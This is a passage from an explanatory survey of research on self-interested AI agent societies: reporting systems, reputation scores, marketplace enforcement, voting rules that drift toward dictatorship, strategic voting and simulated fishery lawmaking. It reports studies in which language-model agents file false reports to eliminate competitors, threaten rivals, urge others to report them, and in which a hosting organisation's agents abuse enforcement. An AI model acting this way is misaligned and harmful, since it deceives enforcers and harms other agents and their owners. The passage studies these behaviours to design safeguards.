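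These results show that position alone can give an agent influence. The hubs in the simulation met more partners than other agents did, but they had no weapons, wealth or extra votes, and the other agents did not know they were well connected. However, the researchers assigned the positions, so the simulations do not show how an agent comes to hold one, or whether others would keep dealing with a hub they had come to distrust.

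The naming game also leaves out conflict of interest. Every agent earns 100 points per match whichever word wins, so an ordinary agent that follows the minority loses nothing in the long run. In the bargaining models, by contrast, a group that takes 70% loses when the norm changes to an equal split. The choice between "she" and "he" makes no difference to the agents' scores, though it could matter to people who read what the agents write.

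Only the committed agents sacrifice anything. While the old word prevails, they usually get −50 from each pairing with an ordinary agent, when conforming would get them 100. A committed agent at a hub has more pairings, so it loses more. Every word earns the same points once everyone agrees on it, so an agent that cared only about its points would not join such a minority. It would need a reason from outside the game, such as an owner who wants a particular word to win. If the new convention made some agents worse off, they would have a reason to resist, for instance by refusing to deal with the minority, but the simulations gave them no way to do so.

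## Agents that use a reporting system against their competitors

Competition can give a self-interested agent a reason to punish norm-breakers, even at some loss to itself. If two agents sell to the same customers, each gains when the other has to leave the market. The gain is the same whether or not the agent that leaves has broken a rule, so a system that relies on agents to report one another may reward false reports as well as true ones.

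Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with groups of language-model agents in three simulated settings:

| Setting | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Basis of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product marketing | Posts an advert for its product | One point for each of 64 simulated users who prefers its post | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot services | Answers the same request as one opponent | One point if more of 5 simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies |
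| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish from a lake that can hold 3,000 | The fish it catches | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two settings and 4 to 20 in the fishery. The instructions listed the norms, gave every agent a duty to report violations, and warned that a report could get its target banned. An agent lost nothing by filing one. In the first version of the system, a single report removed its target, which earned nothing from then on. The other agents could see who had been removed, but not who had reported them.

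### Compliant and non-compliant agents

Half the agents in each group were compliant and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt made the non-compliant ones in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the model Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. They trained the compliant agents on the same amount of good advice and secure code. None of this material concerned advertising, fishing or reports, and every agent was still instructed to follow the norms.

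The second way was to prompt the agents. One prompt told them to win at all costs, another added a hint that they could use the enforcement system to get rid of rivals, and a third explicitly told them to use the reporting tool for this. The compliant agents got a friendly prompt.

GPT-5-mini judged whether each agent had broken a norm by reading its last three rounds, including its written reasoning, and scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1 counted as a violation, and a report was false if GPT-5-mini had not flagged its target. A more thorough check with GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5-mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that GPT-5.4 found, so some of the "false" reports were probably accurate, which would affect the figures for both types of agent.

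### False reports against rivals

The fine-tuned non-compliant agents broke the norms much more often than the compliant ones in all three settings, for instance by inventing product claims and endorsements. In the marketing and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports was also false. The reporting system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones, so it hardly worked as enforcement.

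Some agents wrote down their motive for reporting others. One marketing agent reported another because its product "seems to be a direct competitor to mine". Only non-compliant agents explicitly reasoned about reports as a way to eliminate competitors. A few also sent private messages threatening a rival or asking others to report it. Agents built on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training.

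The chatbot instructions may have encouraged this by mentioning rivalry and reporting together. In early trials the agents rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt told them all to consider how to improve their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. However, the compliant agents received the same instructions and filed a smaller share of false reports.

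### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents mostly reported real violators. Ye and Steinhardt interpret this as strategic, and the arithmetic partly supports them. The lake's stock grows fastest when it is half full, by 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of the 20 agents. An agent that takes 100 uses up 44% of that growth, so removing it helps the others about nine times as much as removing one that takes its share. In marketing, by contrast, an honest advert competes for the same 64 votes as a deceptive one, so an agent gains from the removal of either.

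But an agent that cared only about its catch would have reported restrained fishers too, because reports were free and even those rivals took some fish. Reports in the fishery may also have been more accurate because every agent's catch was public, which made overfishing easy to spot, and because violators were common. In a sample of transcripts, GPT-5-mini flagged 55% of fishery agents and 31% of marketing agents, so even a random report was more likely to be accurate in the fishery. The share of violators cannot explain the contrast with chatbots, though, because GPT-5-mini flagged 56% of those agents.

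Prompted agents told only to win at all costs filed somewhat more false reports than compliant agents in the marketing and chatbot settings, and needed a hint to match the fine-tuned agents. In the fishery they reported almost indiscriminately, and most agents were gone within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents adapted to each setting, while the prompted ones followed orders to be ruthless. The comparison is confounded, though, because only the prompted agents ran on a version of the model that reasons at length before it answers.

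Marketing agents filed false reports at similar rates in groups of 16 and 64, even though they had less to gain in the larger group. Removing one of 16 agents raises the average vote of the rest by about 7%, while removing one of 64 raises it by less than 2%. Perhaps any gain is enough when a report is free, or perhaps the models did not calculate how much they would gain.

### A reliability score for reporters

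One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model for this, Qwen3-0.6B, which was given the accused agent's actions but not its reasoning. This helped, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. Removing agents that file false reports prevents this, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose correct reports the checker rejects.

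Their preferred remedy gives each reporter a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A simpler version gives true and false reports equal weight, so that the score is (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). The two versions compare as follows:

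| Reporter's record | Equal weight | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 false | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 accurate, 5 false | 0.67 | 0.21 |

When an agent files a report, the system adds the reporting agent's score to a running total against the accused, and calls the checker only when that total reaches two thirds. Suppose A, which has no record, reports B. A's score is two thirds, so the checker looks at B. If it finds no violation, B stays and A's score drops to one third. A's next report will then lead to a check only if other reports bring the total to two thirds.

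The last row of the table shows why the penalty has to escalate. With equal weight, an agent can file one false report for every two accurate ones and keep its starting score indefinitely. With the escalating penalty, it needs 6 accurate reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. An agent that files 100 reports can file 33 false ones under the first rule and 5 under the second and still end with at least its starting score.

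### How well it worked

Ye and Steinhardt compared the share of violators that each system removed with the share of compliant agents it removed by mistake. They summarised this in a number that is 1 for random removal and higher for better targeting. The table gives the results for fine-tuned agents and for agents told outright to abuse the reporting tool:

| System | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
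|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability score, equal weight | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reliability score, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The best system wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the system that removed anyone reported, while catching violators at the same rate. The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and agent type, including six not shown in the table.

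The escalating score did less well against agents told to abuse the reporting system. Removing false reporters worked far better against them, because the worst agents lied so often that they were easy to identify. The escalating score never removes an agent for a false report, so a liar stays until someone else reports it for a violation. But removing false reporters did worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots, so it is risky for a platform that does not know what kind of agents it will face. The escalating score usually needed less checking than a system that checks every report, but it needed 71% more in marketing with agents told to abuse the reporting system.

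Small differences in the table mean little. In marketing with fine-tuned agents, the escalating score got 3.40 over four runs, compared with 2.76 over the eight runs in the table.

A score is also only effective against agents that keep the same identity. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could not leave and return under a new name, which would have restored a liar's score to two thirds. This limitation matters on open networks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry where AI agents receive ratings, and found signs that single parties were posing as many reviewers. Without the suspect ratings, many agents had no valid feedback left.

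### A marketplace with eight sets of rules

All these systems act after a violation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares penalties with a way of preventing violations. In its experiment, 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods. It lost 1 for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed, so a one-for-one swap was worth 2 to each side. But an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing, which left its partner 1 worse off.

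The researchers added programmed cheats that never delivered: 4 after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, when they made up 16 of 34 agents. The table shows what the average honest agent earned:

| Rules | How they work | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides hand a trade to a neutral program, neither can cheat | 359 | 1,556 |
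| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and ask for new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal rules | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees each agent's record | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Agents pay 1 to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
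| Private sanctions | Agents pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

When a mediator was available, agents handed it 58% of their trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest. Earnings even rose as cheating agents arrived. The agents had voted at the start to choose the mediator's rules, and they could use the mediator for free.

The two systems that required agents to act against one another came last. Ng and Shen say that agents left private sanctions to others and that fees and fines deterred them from going to court, but neither explanation fits the numbers well. If nobody had paid for sanctions, the market should have looked like the one with messages only, but agents earned 40% less even before the first cheat arrived. A victim that won in court received 3 for a fee of 1, and the court decided from a public record of trades, so honest victims should have been keen to file.

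The agents may have punished the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models contributed to a common fund. It reports that larger contributors often received more punishment, and that allowing punishment slightly lowered contributions. The models with the strongest tendency to punish larger contributors did so in the first round, so they were not taking revenge.

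Contracts did surprisingly badly in the marketplace, given how well they had worked in simpler games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four simple social dilemmas. Without any mechanism, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Reputation systems raised this to between 23% and 32%, mediation to 70% and contracts to 80%. How well contracts work can depend on how much effort they demand. In those games, the players voted on one contract and then played under it, while agents in the marketplace had to negotiate a contract for each deal. The marketplace agents rejected or ignored about 30% of the contracts, broke 21% of those that came due, and completed less than a quarter as many trades as agents with no formal rules.

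Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. They also attacked mediation with language-model saboteurs. The most damaging ones mentioned a real trade and then hinted at a bad motive that nobody could disprove, which lowered honest agents' earnings by 13%. But the first, clumsier saboteurs seemed to raise earnings by 14% compared with the programmed cheats. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs added useful trade, but a difference that large could also be due to chance.

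### Who gains from enforcement by the parties

In Ye and Steinhardt's marketing contest, there are at most 64 votes per round however many agents remain. If reports remove 8 of 16 agents, the other 8 can average 8 votes each instead of 4, whether or not the removed agents were guilty. A system that acts on any report therefore favours agents that are willing to accuse others and lucky enough to escape accusation. A reliability score shifts influence to agents with a good record. But one honest mistake, or one error by the checker, halves the weight of a new agent's next report, and 15 rounds may be too few to regain it.

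Under mediation, an agent gains nothing by accusing its partner, because the partner cannot cheat. Mediation raised average earnings, but some agents gained more than others. The Gini coefficient of earnings was 0.22 under mediation and 0.07 under the regulator, where agents earned 17% less on average.

Both the checker and the mediator have to be impartial, and in these experiments they belonged to the researchers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested a system run by one of the competitors. The agents in its simulated town belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the program that blocked crimes and judged complaints. An honest host prevented every crime, but a cheating host let its own agents commit 71, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents.

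When each organisation could check a shared record of every action for itself, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed that record system themselves, and the agents had no way to attack it. When the host cheated, the victims kept filing complaints that had no effect. They could have proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents from the town, but none did.

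## A group that votes on its own voting rule

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how the agents would make joint decisions. Language-model agents have voted on their own laws in a simulated fishery, and agents that can do this could also vote on the voting rule. Any group with enough votes under the current rule could then replace it with one that suits the group better. A voting rule is self-maintaining if agents who use it to vote on its replacement would keep it. Since about 2000, economists have asked which rules are self-maintaining. Their answers range from simple majority to dictatorship, depending on which replacements the voters may propose and what they do when they are indifferent.

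### Votes, weights and power

The rules below apply to motions that agents can only accept or reject, where rejection leaves things as they are. Majority rule requires support from more than half the agents, and unanimity requires it from all of them. Supermajority rules, such as the 70% threshold in the simulated town Emergence World, lie in between. A weighted rule gives each agent a number of votes and passes a motion if its supporters' votes add up to more than a threshold.

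A winning coalition is a set of voters with enough votes to pass a motion, and it is minimal if it needs every member. Among five agents, majority rule has ten minimal winning coalitions, one for each set of three, while unanimity has only one, made up of all five agents.

These coalitions show who has power better than the weights do. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs more than 50:

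| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would fail without a given voter. Here the count is 3 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because each needs A to pass a motion.

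The same count gives the probability that an agent gets its way, meaning that the outcome matches what it wants. Suppose each agent has a one-half chance of wanting a motion to pass, independently of the others. An agent always gets its way when its vote decides the outcome, and half the time otherwise. A's vote is decisive in three of the four ways that B and C can vote, so A gets its way 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 87.5% of the time. B and C are each decisive in one case out of four and get their way 62.5% of the time. An agent with no vote would still get its way 50% of the time, by luck.

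*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this probability "responsiveness" and describes a theorem that a rule maximises some weighted sum of the voters' responsiveness exactly when it is a weighted majority rule. Ordinary majority rule maximises the plain sum, so any other rule that raises some voters' responsiveness lowers the others' by at least as much in total.

Weighted voting also gives groups a reason to vote as blocks. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) shows that each group does best by casting all its votes for the side most of its members prefer, whatever the other groups do. All but two American states do this in presidential elections. But if no group has half the total weight, some other way of dividing their votes would make every group better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and owners who each run several voting agents could face it.

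### When every vote counts equally

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000; final version 2004) covers only rules that treat all voters alike. Such a rule is just the number of votes a motion needs to pass. Each voter knows how likely it is to favour future changes, but not yet which ones. A rule is self-stable if, under that rule, no other number would get enough votes to replace it.

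If the number of voters is odd and all are equally likely to want change, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if each voter wants only one proposed change in a hundred. Such voters still prefer majority rule to a higher threshold because, however a future vote splits, each of them is more likely to be on the larger side than on the smaller one, so each wants the larger side to win.

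Voters who differ may have no self-stable rule at all. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three voters want change half the time, a fourth wants it 3/8 of the time and a fifth 3/16. They all agree that one vote is too few and five are too many, but they cannot settle on anything in between:

- With a threshold of 4, the first four voters lower it to 3.
- With a threshold of 3, the first three lower it to 2.
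- With a threshold of 2, the last two have enough votes to raise it back to 3.

In other groups, majority rule is unstable but another rule is stable. Suppose six of ten voters want nearly every change and the other four want almost none. The six can use majority rule to lower the threshold from 6 votes to 4, and the four can then raise it again. Only thresholds of 7 and 8 are self-stable.

### A rule that would choose itself

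Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, set a stricter test that gives the current rule no advantage as the status quo. The voters know the options and rank the available voting rules by which option each would pick. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when the voters use it to choose among rules.

Suppose five agents must choose one upgrade for a shared computer:

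| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Cooling | Memory | Storage |
| Two | Memory | Storage | Cooling |
| One | Storage | Memory | Cooling |

Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins. Cooling and memory tie with two each, and we assume ties go to cooling. Under the Borda rule, each agent gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, so memory wins with 7 points against 4 for each of the others. If the agents now use plurality to choose between the two rules, they are in effect choosing between cooling and memory. Three of the five prefer memory, so plurality selects the Borda rule. *Self-selective social choice functions* describes a rule's failure to select itself as a kind of inconsistency.

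A dictator's rule does not have this problem, because no other rule gives the dictator a better option. Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule selects itself in every possible situation if and only if it is dictatorial. A neutral rule treats all options alike, and a unanimous rule picks any option that everyone ranks first.

Koray's result and Barbera and Jackson's are compatible because, in Barbera and Jackson's model, voters keep a rule unless a rival rule defeats it, and they compare rules before they know what they will be voting on.

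### From five voters to one

Barbera and Jackson's voters can raise or lower the threshold, but they cannot take away anyone's vote. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025, revised 2026) drops this restriction. An agent gets its way under rule f with probability u(f). It votes to replace f with g if u(g) is higher than u(f), and votes against if u(g) is lower. The rule f is self-maintaining if every permitted replacement loses a vote counted under f.

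An agent that does equally well under both rules could vote either way. Gafni analyses one case where indifferent agents always vote for the status quo, and another where they may vote in whatever way is worst for the current rule.

Consider five agents that want each motion with even odds, independently. The table shows how often each gets its way:

| Rule | A | B | C | D and E, each | Average |
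|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 53.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Majority of all five | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 65% |
| A and B must both agree | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Either A or B is enough | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| A decides alone | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Under unanimity, all five would vote to switch to majority rule. There is a historical parallel, which Gafni mentions: the Articles of Confederation required all 13 American states to agree, and the constitution that replaced them needed only nine. From majority rule, the agents can reach dictatorship in four steps:

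1. **A, B and C exclude D and E.** With five voters, an agent's vote is decisive in the 6 cases out of 16 where the other four split evenly. With three voters, it is decisive half the time. All three insiders therefore gain, and three votes are enough.
2. **A and B exclude C.** They still get their way 75% of the time, so this happens only if both vote for a change that gains them nothing.
3. **A and B let either vote suffice.** Again neither gains or loses.
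4. **A makes itself dictator.** Its own vote is now enough to pass the motion, and B cannot block it. B could have done the same had it moved first.

After that, nothing changes, because A cannot do better than 100%. Gafni does not work through this example, but his definitions allow every step. His general result covers all rules where extra support never defeats a motion and a unanimous vote always decides it. Among these rules, only dictatorship is self-maintaining when agents have even-odds preferences and may vote either way if indifferent.

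His proof relies on changes to the voting rule that look harmless. If agents A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, one such change lowers the threshold from "more than 50" to "at least 50". Motions that only A supports would then pass, and so would motions that B and C support against A. Each agent gains as much from one kind of motion as it loses from the other, so all three get the result they want exactly as often as before. But A could then pass any motion alone, including one that makes it dictator. Gafni shows that a similar change exists for every rule in which some minimal winning coalition has at least two members.

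How worrying this is depends on the steps where nobody gains. The first step, which shuts out two of the five agents, involves no ties. It also leaves the group worse off on average, since an agent with an equal chance of belonging to any trio would expect to get its way only 65% of the time. Each agent would therefore rather rule out trios in advance, but will still vote for a trio that includes it.

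The later steps need agents to approve changes that do not benefit them. Gafni argues that, given enough time, indifferent voters may vote in any way. A and B remain indifferent about the third step whenever they are equally likely to want a motion, even if that likelihood is not one half. But if A wants motions more often than B, A prefers "either is enough" and B prefers "both must agree", so B blocks the change. Copies of one model doing similar work may want motions equally often, but agents with different tasks and owners probably do not.

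A group could also forbid rules like "either is enough", under which A could pass a motion and B could pass its opposite. Suppose it allows only weighted rules where a motion needs more than half of all votes. Then the agents will never vote for a dictator. Any agent whose vote ever matters gets its way more than 50% of the time. Under another agent's dictatorship, that would drop to 50%, so it votes against the change. Within this class, at least one rule besides dictatorship is self-maintaining even when ties go against it. Under this rule, a motion passes only if one particular agent and at least one other support it. For three agents, this is the rule with 50, 49 and 1 votes where a motion needs more than 50.

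Gafni's interest in the question comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tradable tokens on a blockchain. He cites research on four major DAOs in which the three or four largest token holders could together decide almost every vote. This concentration of power fits his theory, but it may have come from members buying tokens rather than from votes on the rules.

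### Keeping the status quo, and looking ahead

The simplest safeguard is for indifferent agents to vote against change. Gafni finds that three kinds of rule are then self-maintaining whatever the agents jointly believe about future motions:

- a dictatorship
- a majority of three particular agents
- a quasi-dictatorship, where one agent has a veto but needs a partner from a fixed list

In the last two, changing the rule requires the support of two agents that always win when they agree. A new rule could help one of them only when they disagree, at the other's expense, so they never both gain from a change. In the five-agent example, the slide therefore stops at A, B and C, after D and E have lost their votes.

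Other rules can survive if the members share particular beliefs. Suppose everyone expects one motion to matter far more than any other. Only the side that would lose the vote on that motion under the current weighted rule wants a new rule, and it lacks the votes to get one. Gafni shows that for every weighted rule, some shared belief of roughly this kind would keep it in place, but a group cannot count on having that belief.

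Agents could also look further ahead. A coalition might then reject a tempting change because another coalition could use the new rule to harm it. Gafni checked all 1,683 weighted rules for five agents with even-odds preferences. When indifferent agents keep the status quo, 80 rules are self-maintaining, and another 86 become so if agents look ahead. In one of those 86, agent E has two votes, the others have one each, and a motion needs four of the six votes. E gets its way 81.25% of the time and the others 62.5%. The other four have enough votes to restore majority rule, which would raise each of them to 68.75%. But three agents could then take over, leaving out at least one of the four, who would drop to 50%. That agent has reason to refuse the change, and the remaining three would lack the votes to make it.

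Foresight does not prevent majority rule itself from being replaced. A, B and C can see that their three-member committee would last, so they have no reason not to form it.

All of this assumes that votes only express preferences. When a question has a right answer, voters may want others to take part because larger groups make fewer mistakes. In another of Gafni's models, agents with a vote share some spoils equally, and everybody benefits from correct decisions. If each voter is right 60% of the time and 60% of the possible payoff comes from spoils, a committee of 217 is self-maintaining. Each member expects a payoff of about 0.402. A bare majority of 109 could exclude the rest and take a larger share of the spoils, but they would make more mistakes and expect only about 0.399 each.

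A dictatorship and a very small committee are also self-maintaining with these numbers, so the rule a group keeps depends on the one it starts with. If 90% of the payoff comes from spoils, only the dictatorship and the small committee are self-maintaining. More accurate voters need fewer colleagues, and Gafni suggests that AI could shrink the ruling group by improving its members' judgment. He assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of giving more of them a vote.

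### A separate rule for amendments

A constitution can set one rule for ordinary motions and another for changing that rule. Barbera and Jackson show that majority rule is self-stable if amendments require unanimity, however much the voters differ. Gafni extends this result to replacement rules that treat voters unequally, as long as indifferent agents vote to keep the status quo. In the five-agent example, D and E would veto the takeover by A, B and C.

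This safeguard does not depend on ties when each agent is equally likely to prefer either option and the number of agents is odd. Majority rule then gives a higher total than any other rule, so any replacement leaves at least one agent worse off, who votes against it. If indifferent agents vote for the status quo, requiring four votes out of five is enough, since no rule can give four agents more than 68.75% each.

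A weaker requirement, such as two thirds for amendments, can fail. In a group of 16 where 11 voters want nearly every change and 5 want almost none, the 11 have enough votes to lower the threshold for ordinary motions. Amending the voting rule should also take a larger majority than passing an ordinary motion. California used to require a two-thirds majority for school bonds and taxes but let a simple majority of voters change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters chose to lower it to 55%.

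When changing a voting rule requires unanimity, even an unfair rule stays in place unless some replacement would benefit every member. Suppose only A, B and C can vote on ordinary motions, but all five members must agree to amend that rule. D and E would then be excluded for good, even if the rule arose by an early accident, because no change would benefit all three insiders.

Agents may also get around the amendment rule without breaking it. Gafni warns that whoever controls ordinary decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies can make that rule ineffective in practice. Agents can also vote as a block. Suppose A, B and C settle each question among themselves by majority and then all vote for the result. Their three votes carry every motion, and each gets its way 75% of the time, the same as if they had excluded D and E, even though the voting rule hasn't changed. But the member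 that loses the private vote can sometimes win by voting against the block, so the block needs repeated dealings or an enforceable contract to keep its members voting together.

Designers can also deny agents the power to amend the foundational rules. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an economy in which agents write and vote on the rules for particular tasks, and software carries these rules out. Only humans can change the foundational rules, which include minimum quorums and the way the system updates agents' reputations. If the software works as intended, no coalition of agents could vote itself into a dictatorship, but the humans would still need a rule for making their own decisions.

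### Votes that misstate preferences

The agents have so far voted honestly. On a yes-or-no motion, they have no reason to vote otherwise if the voting rule never lets extra support defeat a motion, because voting against a motion they want can only hurt its chances.

With a third option, however, a voter can gain by misstating its preferences. In the vote on the shared computer, plurality picks cooling, the last choice of the agent that wants storage. If that agent votes for memory instead of storage, memory wins by three votes to two, and the agent gets its second choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule that has three or more possible winners and leaves nothing to chance allows this in some situation, unless the rule is a dictatorship.

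This theorem is closely related to Koray's. He showed that a neutral and unanimous rule selects itself in every situation if and only if no voter ever gains by lying and the group's choice between two options does not depend on how voters rank a third.

Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* argues that strategic voting is a bigger problem with software agents than with people, because agents may have the computing power to work out complex strategies. Many systems do little to prevent strategic voting. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2024 survey which found that 68% of 52 designs for groups of language-model agents either let one agent decide or used simple plurality.

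*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models can work out how to get a better result by voting falsely. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, and in half of them the model could gain from a false ballot. The model receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. It has at most 120 possible ballots, so a program can try them all and determine exactly which ones would give the model a better result.

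The benchmark uses plurality, Borda and three other rules:

- **Approval:** voters mark as many options as they like, and the one with the most marks wins.
- **Instant runoff:** the option with the fewest first choices drops out, and the count repeats until one is left.
- **Copeland:** the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons wins.

Each election comes with four different prompts. They ask the model to vote sincerely, ask it to get the best result for itself, remind it that honest voting matters, or tell it to act as an expert on voting. With four models, this would produce 9,600 ballots. The paper reports no results for language models, only the scores of three simple strategies for comparison:

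| Strategy | Finds a profitable false vote when there is one | Votes falsely when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote honestly | 0% | 0% |
| Choose a valid ballot at random | 22.01% | 92.76% |
| Try every ballot | 100% | 0% |

A model that finds profitable lies in about a fifth of the elections may therefore just be guessing. The second column helps distinguish guessing from strategy, because a good strategist votes honestly when lying gains it nothing. When a profitable lie exists, the best one produces a winner that the voter ranks 1.26 places higher on average.

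Random ballots succeed least often under Borda (12.81%) and most often under instant runoff (29.93%). Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 100,000 small neural networks that found the opposite pattern. When the networks had limited information about the other votes, they learned to manipulate Borda fairly easily but had trouble with instant runoff. So a rule can be hard to exploit on purpose even if many false ballots happen to work under it.

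Some related evidence on language models comes from matching, where agents rank the partners or places they want and a procedure assigns them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents could misreport their preferences. They seemed to understand how to do this under the Boston mechanism, which considers first choices first when filling places and is known to reward strategic rankings. Under EADA, a more complex procedure, few got a better match by misreporting. Even with preferences that should have made manipulation possible, their false reports often left them worse off than honest ones.

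## Agents that write and vote on the laws of a fishery

Strategic voters choose among options someone else wrote. When agents also write the proposals, they can pass the law their group needs, or reject it because it would hurt them. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulated fisheries.

Most of these build on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) summarises its rules. Language-model agents share a pool of up to 100 units for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent privately decides how much to take. What remains then doubles, up to 100, but the pool collapses once it falls below 5. Between harvests, the agents learn what each one took and try to persuade one another. Agreements are not binding, so an agent can promise restraint and still take as much as it likes.

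### A lake for five and a lake for four

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added binding laws. Five agents fish for 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. An agent that catches fewer has to use its savings and starves if they do not cover the gap.

A full lake refills as long as the agents leave half of the fish. In the abundant setting it holds 100 fish, so they can take 50 per round, and they need only 35. But if they took 60 per round, the stock would recover to only 80 fish and then 40, and the third harvest would empty the lake.

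In the fatal setting, the lake's capacity shrinks from 100 to 85, 70 and then 56, where it stays. At 56, the lake yields 28 fish per round, enough for four agents but not five. The early rounds offer a surplus, since the agents can take 57.5, 50 and 42 fish and still keep the lake at capacity. If five agents saved every fish they did not need, they would have 44.5 fish, enough to cover the later shortfall of 7 per round for six rounds. From round 10 they would have to fish down the stock, and in round 12 the lake would hold only 24 of the 35 fish they need. Five agents therefore cannot live from fishing alone, as Rehm states, though they would come close if they saved carefully. If one agent leaves early, the other four can live off the lake to the end.

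### Laws that run as code

After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, take back what an agent catches above its cap, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game. It cannot create resources. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones to the agents that wrote them, who get two chances to fix them. The voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not the program. If a majority approves the law, it runs in every later round until the agents repeal it.

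This means the agents spend nothing on sanctions. The software takes back excess catches, whereas in Ng and Shen's marketplace an agent had to pay to punish a cheat. But the test run checks a law only against the current state of the game. One law topped up the accounts of poor agents without taking the money from the treasury. No agent was poor enough to trigger a payment during the test, so the law went to a vote and passed. Whenever an agent later qualified, the software cancelled the payment because it would have created resources from nothing.

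### Self-government in good times and bad

Rehm ran 40 games in each setting, five with each of eight models, none of them a current flagship. A group counted as intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. With abundant fish, 21 of 40 groups (52.5%) stayed intact without laws and 30 (75.0%) with them. If laws had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained most from laws, rising from zero intact groups out of five to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

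Mistral Large 3 failed every time, with or without laws. Its groups without laws never overfished, yet on average only 1.6 of their five agents survived to the end, presumably because the rest caught too few fish to feed themselves. Catch caps, the most common kind of law, cannot help agents that catch too little.

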